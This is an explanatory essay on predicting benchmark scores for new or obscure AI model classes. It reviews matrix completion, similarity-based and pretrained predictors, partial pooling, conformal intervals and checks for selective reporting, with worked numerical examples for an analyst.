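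Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two numbers per model because two gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Two was still best in logits when they removed the newest 17 models from the fit and used older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest, one model at a time. They also examined small parts of the table with no missing scores. In one, with 11 models and seven benchmarks, one factor explained 78% of the variance and two explained 91%.

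This method was chosen from 84 combinations of score transformation and prediction method. Each combination had to predict a hidden half of each model's known scores from the other half and the rest of the table. The chosen version had a median error of 4.63 points. Some regression methods were about as accurate, but the best of them left between 14% and 40% of the hidden scores blank, because they need two benchmarks or two models to share at least five results. They would probably leave even more blanks for a model with few scores.

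Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 points without them. When a name is famous, a language model can draw on reputation and perhaps on memorised results. The analyst's company has no reputation, so she should expect an error closer to 4.70 points at best.

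### Accuracy with one, five and ten scores

Predicting hidden scores for a model already in the table is easier than predicting scores for a new release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores for the new model, and predicted the rest.

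| Seed scores | Published median error | Rough median error on the hidden scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points | 5 points |

The published errors are lower than the errors on unseen scores, because they count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 21 known scores and the researchers reveal 10 of them. The 21 errors then consist of 10 zeros and 11 real errors, so the median is the smallest real error.

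The last column of the table roughly corrects for this. It assumes that each model has 31 known scores, the average in the full table, and that the real errors follow a bell curve. With ten seed scores, the published median would be the sixth smallest of 21 real errors, and the true median would be about twice as large. With one seed score, the correction hardly changes the median.

On these rough figures, the first four extra scores cut the error by more than a third, while the next five cut it by only about a sixth. Five scores is therefore a reasonable number for an overview of a prominent model. But a median error of six points means half the predictions are off by more than that.

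Whether this is good enough depends on the question. In the test that hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress put 83.8% of pairs of models in the right order on a typical benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. The analyst could fairly safely tell her employer that the model is well behind the best in chemistry, but she would find it much harder to say whether it is just behind or level.

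### Why an obscure model would probably do worse

Each of the 27 test models had more than 20 published scores, so that enough would remain to check the predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had already removed every model with fewer than 15 scores. The test therefore shows how well the predictions work for much-studied models when all but a few of their scores are hidden. A model with only five published scores may differ in other ways, such as being weaker or more specialised.

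Without the filter, the median error in the test that hid half the scores was only slightly higher, at 4.92 points instead of 4.63. But that median weights all hidden scores equally, so a model with 40 known scores counts ten times as much as a model with four. The error for poorly documented models could be much larger and barely change the median.

Among the 84 models that passed the filter, the hardest to predict had about 40 times the error of the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, nine about the models and seven about the benchmarks. For some they looked for a correlation with error, and for others they removed data and checked whether predictions got worse. They accepted an effect only if its p-value was below 0.01 on two measures of error, meaning that if there were no real effect, one at least that large would appear less than 1% of the time.

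Five features were associated with better predictions. Predictions improved when BenchPress had more of the model's own scores, and when the table included a close peer, meaning a model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more. Recent models in the table also helped. When the researchers predicted the newest third of the models from three seed scores each, fitting the method to the middle third worked better than fitting it to the oldest third. Higher-scoring models were easier to predict than lower-scoring ones, and reasoning models were easier to predict than others.

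Most of these findings are bad news for the analyst. Her model has few scores, and it may well be weak if it is small or comes from an inexperienced team. She also can't easily tell whether it has a close peer before she tests it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear effect from removing all other models by the same developer. The p-values were 0.011 and 0.094, which narrowly missed their threshold on one measure and missed it by more on the other. These results are too close to the threshold to conclude that related models don't help. If the effect is small, a company with no earlier models in the table would be at only a slight disadvantage. Model size also had no clear effect, but only 25 models had a published size.

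Predictions were worse when a benchmark's scores varied widely between models, when few models had taken it, and when no other benchmark closely tracked it. Removing every other benchmark in the same subject made no detectable difference. A coding score may therefore be as predictable from maths and science tests as from other coding tests, at least for general-purpose models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't make reliable predictions for a model whose mix of abilities is unlike that of any model in the table. They suggest using information about architecture, training data and size to find similar models, but have not tested this. They also haven't tried BenchPress in fields such as robotics.

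*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from its results on a small part of the benchmark. It found that predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used to fit the predictor, which suggests that close peers are important. Accuracy falls when the new model is stronger than those models or differs from them in other ways. Predictions therefore tend to fail on the most capable and most unusual models, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

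### Predicting a model from other developers' models

Helm and colleagues ran a test closer to the analyst's situation. Before predicting a model's scores, they removed every model by the same developer. Their method also uses the text of the models' answers, which BenchPress does not use.

They measure how similar two models i and j are with

A_ij = Σ k_Q(q, q′) k_R(r, r′) / Σ k_Q(q, q′).

The sums run over every question q that model i answered and every question q′ that model j answered, with r and r′ as the two answers. k_Q is large when the questions are alike, and k_R is large when the answers are alike. The formula can therefore compare two models that never answered the same question. For example, it gives more weight to a question about solving a quadratic equation paired with one about solving a cubic than to a question about an equation paired with one about a legal contract.

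The software then places the models in an eight-dimensional space, with similar models close together. To predict a model's score on a test, it averages the scores of the five nearest models that have taken that test. Helm and colleagues compared this with the kind of low-rank matrix completion that BenchPress uses. They hid half of the model-task pairs in two collections of results, HELM and part of the larger store that Batzner and colleagues maintain. The table gives the mean error in percentage points on tasks for which the target model had answered no questions.

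| Method | HELM, 10 models | HELM, 93 models | Larger store, 10 models | Larger store, 45 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | 13.9 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Similarity of answers | 12.0 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

The answers helped most when there were few other models to learn from. With all 93 HELM models, the two methods performed almost equally well. With ten models and only a fifth of the model-task pairs visible, errors rose to 20.8 points for matrix completion and 17.1 for the new method.

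Even the better figures for matrix completion are about twice BenchPress's published median of 4.63. Removing the developer's other models may explain part of the gap, but the results aren't directly comparable. Helm and colleagues used different tests and far fewer of them, and they report the mean, which a few large misses can raise well above the median. Still, an analyst with a model from an unknown company should plan for errors closer to ten points than five.

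An evaluator can use the answer-based method only if other evaluators have kept their models' answers, and most public leaderboards publish only scores. Helm and colleagues also hid results at random. They acknowledge that real gaps are not random, so their reported errors may also be too low for a neglected model.

### A pretrained network for incomplete tables

BenchPress learns everything from one table. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) instead trained a transformer called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial tables with missing cells, so that it can fill in a real table without further training. They tested it on film ratings, economic data and four tables of benchmark scores.

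For the benchmark scores, Saha and colleagues hid about a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each one's results on up to 15 chosen tests, and predicted the rest. One of the tables was an early version of the BenchPress data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. They compared MatrixFormer with a simpler predictor, which in the case of one seed test reduces to

predicted score = r × seed score / 1.01,

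where both scores are in standard deviations from the average and r is the correlation between the two tests. If a model is one standard deviation above average on the seed test and r is 0.7, the prediction for the other test is about 0.7. BenchPress would predict 1 in this case. The simpler rule is more cautious because it allows for the seed score being partly luck or a special strength.

On the BenchPress data, MatrixFormer's root-mean-square error with 15 chosen tests was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for the simpler predictor, which did little better than guessing the average for every benchmark. MatrixFormer's error was therefore only about a quarter lower than the error from guessing the average.

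This looks much worse than Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results, but the two tests differ. Only a third of the cells in this table were full, so choosing 15 tests would reveal about five scores for a typical model. Root-mean-square error also gives extra weight to large misses, whose size doesn't affect a median. Saha and colleagues did not run BenchPress's own method, so their results don't show which method is better.

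On a complete table of 5,452 models' scores in the 57 subjects of MMLU, the simpler predictor had an error of 0.27, slightly better than MatrixFormer's 0.29. Both errors are far lower than on the BenchPress data. Having thousands of models and complete scores seems to matter more than the choice of method, and rarely studied classes have neither. The test was also easier than that of Helm and colleagues in one respect, because a hidden model's close relatives could remain in the table.

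### Measurements taken early in training

The studies above predict one benchmark from others. An analyst may instead have a model's scores from early in training, if the developer releases checkpoints. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a model's accuracy for the rest of a training run, using its accuracies from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that the model gives to words in ordinary text.

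The network learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of training text, with results on 66 tasks. Hu and colleagues tested it on new random starts, a new text collection, new model families and new tasks. The new families were Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve that predicts accuracy from loss.

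The S-curve's error was about four times as large on the new families as on new random starts, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Architecture can't explain all of this increase, because the new families also differed in size and training text, and Pythia is an ordinary transformer.

A simplified version of the network, given only the new model's early accuracies and no information about its loss, beat the S-curve on nine of the ten benchmarks or benchmark groups for which Hu and colleagues list results. On HellaSwag, its average error was 0.9 points, against 4.0 for the S-curve. The S-curve was based entirely on other models' results, so a short record of the new model's own accuracy was more useful for prediction than perfect knowledge of its loss.

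This doesn't help the analyst forecast the announced larger version, which has no available results from early in training. If the developer shared results from the first fifth of that training run, the analyst could forecast the larger version much better than from the smaller model alone. The evidence for unusual architectures is limited because OLMo-Hybrid-7B was the only test model that wasn't a transformer.

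### Choosing which tests to run first

The analyst should start by listing the scores that her employer's decision depends on, then test the model on at least a sample of the questions behind each one. If the model's true score is 50%, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). With 50 questions, the standard deviation is about 7 points and the median error is 4.8. That error is as low as the one BenchPress published for predictions from five seed scores, and direct measurement doesn't require her model to resemble any other.

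Helm and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On HELM, a model's plain score on eight questions from a task had a mean error of 9.2 points. Matrix completion from other tasks had a mean error of 10.5 points, even with all 93 models. Combining the eight-question score with predictions based on the similarity of answers lowered the error to 7.3 points.

Sampling questions can also reduce the number of answers needed from each benchmark. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, and an evaluator could use about the same number to ask 50 questions from each of 240 benchmarks. In practice, the setup work would limit her to far fewer benchmarks. Prediction is therefore most useful for tests that are slow to set up, take hours per task or are not open to outsiders.

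To predict the remaining scores, she needs to run a few benchmarks in full. Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose theirs one at a time, adding whichever most reduces the prediction error across the table. Their best five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), the programming-contest rating Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. A cheaper set is GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the code-editing test Aider Polyglot, and two maths tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2026.

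The published median errors are 3.93 points for the first set and 4.55 for the second. Both figures include the seeds as perfect predictions, and the researchers used the same scores to choose the sets and to measure the error. They say anyone with a different table should repeat the selection.

The first set would also work poorly for a weak model. A small model may score close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-1, and those scores would hardly distinguish it from other small models. She could run MMLU-Pro first to find the model's rough level, then choose the other seeds to suit that level.

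Next, she should drop candidate tests that have scores for few comparable models. In one of Saha and colleagues' experiments, the selection rule chose a test with only two known scores. One model scored 15 standard deviations above the average on it, and the simpler predictor's error for that whole group of models rose to about twice MatrixFormer's. Recent models of similar strength are the most useful comparisons, if she can copy the settings used to test them.

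The seed tests should also differ from each other. If two maths contests correlate at 0.95, running one leaves only about 10% of the variance in the other unexplained. A coding test that correlates with the first contest at 0.6 still has 64% unexplained, so it is usually the better second choice. But she shouldn't just pick the least predictable test, because a test that doesn't correlate with any others won't help her predict the scores she still lacks. One selection rule that Saha and colleagues tried avoids this by choosing the test that is most informative about all the tests not yet chosen.

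A second test of the same kind can be worthwhile when the first is short. AIME 2026 has only 30 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score of 50% a standard deviation of about 9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's procedure sometimes picks two such contests for this reason.

She may change the list based on what she knows about the model, since diffusion and state-space models have the unusual mixes of abilities described earlier. If she is unfamiliar with the developer, at least one test should be private or newly written.

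Once she has five results, she can check whether prediction works for her model by hiding each score in turn and predicting it from the other four. If the median error is normally about 6 points and errors follow a bell curve, about one prediction in 20 should miss by more than 18 points. One such miss among the five would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time, but two or more only about 2% of the time. Real errors include more large misses than a bell curve does, so two misses suggest, but don't prove, that prediction works poorly for her model. If she sees two, she should stop filling in the table and use her remaining time to run sampled questions from the benchmarks that matter most. BenchPress also gives each prediction a reliability score, which can help her decide where to start.

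## Estimating uncertainty when few classes have been measured

A forecast for a new model class depends on how much the known classes differ from one another, so its sample size is the number of classes, not the number of models. An analyst with results for 200 models from five classes has a sample of five. If she treats the models as 200 independent examples, her forecast for a sixth class will look much more certain than it is.

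### Predicting a sixth class from five

In an invented example, five classes have been measured. Each has an offset, which is how far its models usually score, in logits, above or below the average class at the same compute. The five offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average class scores 50% on the benchmark. If offsets follow a bell curve and the analyst knows its centre and spread exactly, 95% of new classes fall within 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.98 logits, of the average, which means they score between 27% and 73%.

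She has only estimated the centre and spread, though, and from just five numbers. The interval that allows for this is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K),

where K is the number of measured classes, and x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of their offsets. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and grows as K shrinks. For five classes it is 2.78, so the interval is ±2.78 × 0.5 × √1.2, or ±1.52 logits. The forecast for the sixth class is therefore 18% to 82%.

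| Classes measured | 95% interval in logits | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±7.78 | 0% to 100% |
| 3 | ±2.48 | 8% to 92% |
| 5 | ±1.52 | 18% to 82% |
| 10 | ±1.19 | 23% to 77% |
| 20 | ±1.07 | 25% to 75% |
| Centre and spread known exactly | ±0.98 | 27% to 73% |

Measuring five more classes would narrow the range by 10 points. Testing more models from the same five classes would barely narrow it, because the number of classes, K, would still be five.

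Counting models instead of classes also makes the average look too certain. Suppose the analyst has 40 models from each of five classes, and models within a class differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. If she treats all 200 models as independent, the standard error of the overall average is 0.04 logits. The correct figure is 0.22, nearly all of it because she has only five classes. Her 200 models estimate the average about as precisely as seven independent ones would.

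The method of Cai and colleagues, which treats each family's efficiency as a random draw, depends on the number of families in the same way. Their proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the number of families to keep growing, but the number of models in each family can stay fixed.

Whether to count earlier families or earlier classes depends on what is new about the model. An ordinary transformer from an unfamiliar company is a new family within a well-measured class, and Cai and colleagues had 170 families to learn from. The first model with a new architecture belongs to a new class, and there may be only a handful of earlier classes. Splitting those classes more finely doesn't help. Masked, uniform and block diffusion share most of their method, so counting them as three independent classes would make the interval too narrow.

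### Partial pooling

The analyst can narrow the range a lot by testing one model from the new class. She can then use partial pooling to combine this noisy measurement of the class with what she knows about other classes' results.

Let the true offsets of classes follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation τ. The new class has true offset θ, and the measurement y differs from θ by an error with standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is a standard deviation, not the S-curve of the earlier formulas.) The most plausible θ is close to both y and μ, so it minimises

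(θ − μ)²/τ² + (y − θ)²/σ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ̂ = w y + (1 − w) μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w on the measurement rises from near 0 to near 1 as classes differ more and the measurement becomes more precise. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of σ√w, which is always smaller than σ.

Suppose τ is 0.5, σ is 0.3 and the new class measures 1.0 logit below average. The measurement's weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, so the estimate is 0.74 logits below average with a standard deviation of 0.26. Converted to scores, the measurement alone gives 27%, and the pooled estimate is 32% with a 95% range of 22% to 44%. The range has narrowed from 64 points to 22, partly because this calculation treats μ and τ as known.

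A σ of 0.3 is optimistic because the choice of questions alone produces about that much error on a 50-question test at a score near 30%, and σ should also cover variation between runs and the tested model's own peculiarities. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than question sampling predicts, especially for agents. Adding a term for the extra variation markedly improved their fit on the maths contest AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. If σ is 0.6, the weight falls to 0.41 and the estimate rises to 40%, with a range of 24% to 58%.

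### HiBayES, an application to AI evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from AISI that applies partial pooling to evaluation results. The software groups answers by benchmark, benchmarks by subject area, and subject areas by model. It estimates all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another reasoning test.

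The simplest example in HiBayES tests one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model solved about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning ones. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, since it treats each subject as one observation of what the model can do. A forecaster who averages over models instead of classes makes the same mistake as someone who averages over all these questions.

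Pooling changed little when Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. They stress that the usual standard errors were narrower than their own intervals, but a range of one standard error either side covers about 68% of chance variation, while their intervals cover 95%. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science programming problems, their interval for Claude was 34% to 40%, the same as an ordinary 95% interval for a score of 37% on 1,000 questions.

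The third example is GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, with 165 tasks and ten attempts per task for each model and setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so ten attempts gave little more information than one. A formula that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results much better than one that treated attempts as independent.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical modelling with three simpler methods. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of answers. The simplest methods, which ignored the grouping, gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models.

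These results support using partial pooling to describe tested models, but not necessarily to forecast untested ones. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting a model from others by the same developer or family as future work.

### The spread between classes is itself uncertain

The worked examples assumed τ was 0.5, but five classes are too few to estimate it that precisely. If their offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread is 0.30 to 1.44 logits. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the forecast for the new class, before any measurement and after the one measurement that was 1.0 below average with a σ of 0.3.

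| True spread τ | Range with no measurement | Weight on the measurement | Estimate after it | Range after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 36% to 64% | 0.50 | 38% | 29% to 48% |
| 0.50 | 27% to 73% | 0.74 | 32% | 22% to 44% |
| 1.44 | 6% to 94% | 0.96 | 28% | 18% to 41% |

Without a measurement, the width of the forecast range depends almost directly on τ and can be 28 or 88 points. After one measurement, the forecasts in all three rows are fairly similar, so a little direct evidence about the new class improves the forecast more than a better estimate of τ would.

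Bayesian methods average over the plausible values of an uncertain τ, starting from a prior, which gives the plausibility of each value before any data are seen. The prior hardly matters with hundreds of classes, but it can matter a lot with five. For the spread between their two models, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 logits. The same prior would lower the most likely τ for the five invented classes from 0.5 to about 0.29, while a prior ten times wider would lower it only to 0.49.

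The tight prior seems to have done no harm in the HiBayES examples. Luettgau and colleagues used it for the spread between subjects, and although coding and reasoning were 1.8 logits apart, both estimates stayed close to the raw scores because thousands of answers outweighed the prior. An unmeasured class has no answers to outweigh it, so an analyst who copies default settings from software of this kind could get sensible estimates for every class she has measured and a far too narrow range for the next one. She should state her prior on τ and repeat the forecast with a narrower and a wider one.

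### When borrowing makes the estimate worse

Partial pooling also assumes that the new class comes from the same population as the known ones. Suppose the five known classes are all transformer variants, and the new class works so differently that its true offset is −2. Even if the measurement is exactly right, the formula shrinks the estimate to −1.47, with a 95% range from −1.97 to −0.97 that just misses the true value. The estimated score is then 19%, while the true score is 12%.

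The error can be compared with that of using the measurement alone. If the class truly lies a distance Δ from the average, pooling has the lower expected squared error when

(1 − w)²Δ² + w²σ² < σ².

If the standard deviation between classes is τ = 0.5 logits and the standard deviation of measurement error is σ = 0.3 logits, pooling a class's measurement with the average across classes reduces the typical error for classes within about 0.77 logits of that average. For a class 2 logits away, pooling has a typical error of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the measurement alone.

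The analyst doesn't know Δ, so she has to judge from the data whether borrowing will help. In *When to Transfer*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025) developed a formal rule for linear prediction problems. The rule estimates how much adding data from another source would reduce error on the target task, and adds the data only if a statistical test supports a gain. The researchers show that the rule avoids harmful borrowing with high probability, and they report consistent gains on artificial and real data. They did not test it on AI forecasts, and it needs more data from the target than one or two scores.

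A cruder check is to compare the new class's distance from the average with the distance expected by chance. Given the spread between classes, the uncertainty in the average and the measurement error, a new class should typically land within √(0.5² × 1.2 + 0.3²), or 0.62 logits, of the average. A measurement of −2 is 3.2 times that far away. Because the spread is estimated from only five classes, a result this extreme would still happen about 3% of the time if the new class were like the others. That is unusual enough for the analyst to report the measurement without pooling and to test the class further.

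### Conformal intervals

All the intervals so far rely on a bell curve, and five classes are too few to check the shape of a distribution. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using the errors a method has actually made. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) explains the basic method and extends it to grouped data.

In a common version, the analyst fits her predictor to some of the classes and sets the rest aside for calibration. She predicts one score for each of the n calibration classes and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. If the new class is like the calibration classes, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is then at least k/(n + 1). For a 90% interval she takes

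k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up,

and reports her prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest error.

With nine calibration classes, k is 9, so she uses the largest error. With eight, k is still 9 but there is no ninth error, so only an infinitely wide interval can guarantee 90%. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration classes, and a 95% interval needs at least 19, in addition to the classes used to fit the predictor. With five calibration classes, a finite interval can guarantee at most 5/6, or about 83%. The earlier formula gave a finite 95% interval from five classes only because it assumed a bell curve.

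Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the classes would not change the probability of the data. This would hold if someone drew the calibration classes and the new class at random from one pool. In practice, researchers choose which architectures to develop and test, and the new class comes later than the others. If it is the first to learn from proteins instead of text, exchangeability is hard to defend. A conformal interval does not widen to account for a failure of this assumption.

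A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all the models an analyst might be asked to predict. If 95% of future models are ordinary transformers and the intervals cover 94% of them, the intervals can cover only 14% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. So if an analyst calibrates on a mixed collection of models, the 90% figure may be correct overall but nearly uninformative for rare classes.

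### Using several models from each class

Results usually come from several models per class. Models in the same class are more like each other than like a model from a new class, so individual models are not exchangeable. Dunn and colleagues had in mind data with the same structure, such as repeated observations of medical patients. Here, each class corresponds to a patient and each model to an observation.

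A simple solution is to draw one observation at random from each group and discard the others. The remaining observations are exchangeable with one from a new group. If the method uses the scores themselves instead of prediction errors, the 90% interval runs from a low observed score to a high one and requires at least 19 groups. This method wastes most of the data, and another random draw could give a different interval.

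Repeating the draw many times and averaging makes the result more stable but lowers the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 90% interval to 80%, although Dunn and colleagues found coverage close to the nominal level in practice. To guarantee 90%, an analyst would need a nominal 95% interval, which requires at least 40 groups.

Dunn and colleagues also tried averaging the groups' distributions, weighting each group equally, and taking the interval from the average. They recommend this method when approximate coverage is good enough. It produces an interval from any number of groups, even one, but its coverage becomes correct only as the number of groups grows large. A reasonable-looking interval from five classes therefore doesn't show that she has enough data.

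*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also credits Lee and colleagues with hierarchical conformal prediction, a method for predicting a new observation from an unseen group. One way to build a 90% prediction interval for a model from an unseen class is to give each of K measured classes a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its models' errors. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which stands for the unseen class. The interval uses the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%.

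This method uses every model but gives a class with 160 models no more weight than a class with two. It still needs at least nine calibration classes to produce a finite 90% interval. With 19 classes, the analyst can ignore the largest errors up to the total weight of one class, so a single outlier no longer determines the interval's width.

### Reliability scores for single predictions

Some missing scores are much easier to predict than others, so an analyst can't tell from the average error which predictions to trust. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore trained small neural networks to estimate how far off each BenchPress prediction is likely to be.

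One network uses how much the predictions of 14 other versions of the predictor differ from BenchPress's and from each other. Another uses how much evidence the table contains, such as the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark and how closely the best peer matches the model. A hybrid uses both. The researchers tested each network on scores it was not trained on.

| Predictions kept, most trusted first | Median error with the hybrid |
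|---|---|
| 20% | 1.83 points |
| 40% | 2.51 points |
| 60% | 3.10 points |
| All | 4.63 points |

The hybrid can thus identify predictions that are accurate enough for many purposes and others worth replacing with a real test. To turn its risk scores into intervals, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided each known error by its risk score and took the 90th percentile of these ratios. If that percentile is 3, a new prediction with a risk score of 4 has an interval of ±12 points (3 × 4).

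The resulting 90% intervals were about 27 points wide (±13.5), and the 95% intervals were 35 points wide. If the errors, which had a median of 4.63 points, followed a bell curve, the 95% intervals would only need to be about 27 points wide. Large errors are therefore more common than the median suggests. Disagreement between predictors supplied most of the useful information, since it alone gave 90% intervals 27.4 points wide.

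The intervals also narrow as more models are scored on the benchmark. In a separate test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed only some of each benchmark's scores and calibrated that benchmark's intervals on the other benchmarks. The median 80% interval was 32 points wide with five known scores and 23 points wide with 20. Coverage stayed close to 80% in both cases.

For a model from a new class, the risk score would probably be high, because the model would have few known scores and no close peer. That would be a useful warning, but the number would be unreliable because Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated the score on well-documented models and did not hold out whole classes. Agreement between predictors can also be misleading. They all learn from the same table, so if no model in it has trouble recalling long passages, none of them will predict that weakness in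 a state-space model.

### Scores that are missing because they were poor

Partial pooling and conformal prediction can both give misleading estimates if poor results tend to stay unpublished. The analyst usually can't tell from the published scores whether this has happened, but she can calculate how bad the missing scores would have to be to change her conclusion. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

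Suppose a developer reports six of ten standard benchmarks, and its model does 0.3 logits better on them than its scale would predict. If the four missing results are like the published ones, the average over all ten is also 0.3. If they are worse by an amount δ, the average is

0.3 − 0.4 × δ.

The model is better than expected by 0.1 with δ = 0.5 and worse by 0.1 with δ = 1. The conclusion reverses at δ = 0.75, which is the difference between a score of 50% and one of 32%. The analyst can then judge whether a gap of that size is believable. For a developer that published 19 of 20 results, δ would have to be 6 to cancel the same lead, so selective reporting could hardly explain it.

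She can also measure δ directly. If she has time to run five benchmarks, including one or two that the developer left out would show whether the model does worse on them than the published scores predict. Scores from sources other than the model's developer also help. They make up roughly half of the BenchPress table, though outside evaluators also choose which models and tests to run.

Selection between classes is harder to see, because researchers may try an architecture on a small scale, find that it does badly and never publish the result. Suppose true class offsets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but only the better half of classes are published. The published classes then have a mean offset of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Even with data on many published classes, a forecaster would predict that 95% of new classes score between 45% and 73%. The correct range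 is 27% to 73%, and more than a third of new classes would score below 45%.

Tests on published scores can't reveal this error, so the forecaster can only repeat the calculation with a lower average and a wider spread, and report how much the range changes. The adjustment matters more for an architecture that has only been proposed than for a class that has already been released, because the released class has passed the same filter as the others.

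### Leave-one-class-out tests

The most direct way to check a forecasting method is to pretend that a known class is new. The analyst removes every model of that class, including hybrids and retrained copies that would reveal information about it. Using only the remaining classes, she repeats the whole procedure, including choosing the seed benchmarks and estimating τ. If she expects to have two scores for a model from a new class, she uses two scores from each removed model to predict its others. After doing this for every class, she counts how often the actual scores fell inside their predicted intervals.

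She should report the counts by class, as in this invented example with 90% intervals and one predicted result per model.

| Class left out | Models | Results inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformers | 160 | 150 | 94% |
| Hybrids | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| State-space models | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Diffusion models | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Encoder-decoder models | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Coverage is exactly 90% across all 200 models, but the average of the five class coverages is 71%, which is a better guide to coverage for a sixth class. The row for ordinary transformers is also the least relevant, because nobody needs to predict transformers from a few unusual models.

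Testing prediction intervals on a few classes can expose a bad method, but it can't prove that a method is good. Suppose an analyst predicts an interval for one result in each of five classes, and all five results fall inside their intervals. This would happen 17% of the time even if the method's true coverage were only 70%. She would need 29 successes in a row, each on a different class, to be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 90%.

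Coverage should also be reported with interval width, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result. The interval score combines the two. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times how far the result falls outside the interval, and lower is better. If the sixth class in the first example scores 50%, the narrow range of 27% to 73% gets 46 and the wide range of 18% to 82% gets 64. If the class scores 20%, the wide range still gets 64, but the narrow one gets 46 + 40 × 7 = 326.

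### When to decline to forecast

Before seeing the forecast, an analyst should decide what would make her decline to answer, because almost any range can seem informative afterwards. She can base her rule on the decision her employer has to make. If that decision depends on whether the new class typically scores above 50%, she answers only if the whole interval lies on one side of 50% and the answer stays the same under reasonable changes to τ, σ and any assumption about missing scores. If the method did badly in leave-one-class-out tests on the most similar classes, she declines regardless of the interval.

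By this rule, she can't answer the question for the sixth class before testing it, because the range is 18% to 82%. After the measurement of 1.0 logit below average, the top of the range falls to 48%, 44% or 41%, depending on τ. The developer's choice of what to publish doesn't affect her own test, so she could report that the class probably scores below 50%.

But that answer assumes a σ of 0.3. With the more cautious σ of 0.6 and τ at 0.5, the range is 24% to 58%, and she should decline. She can still publish the range and say what would settle the question. If she tested three models from the class, and their independent measurements again averaged 1.0 logit below the other classes, the top of the range would fall to 47%.
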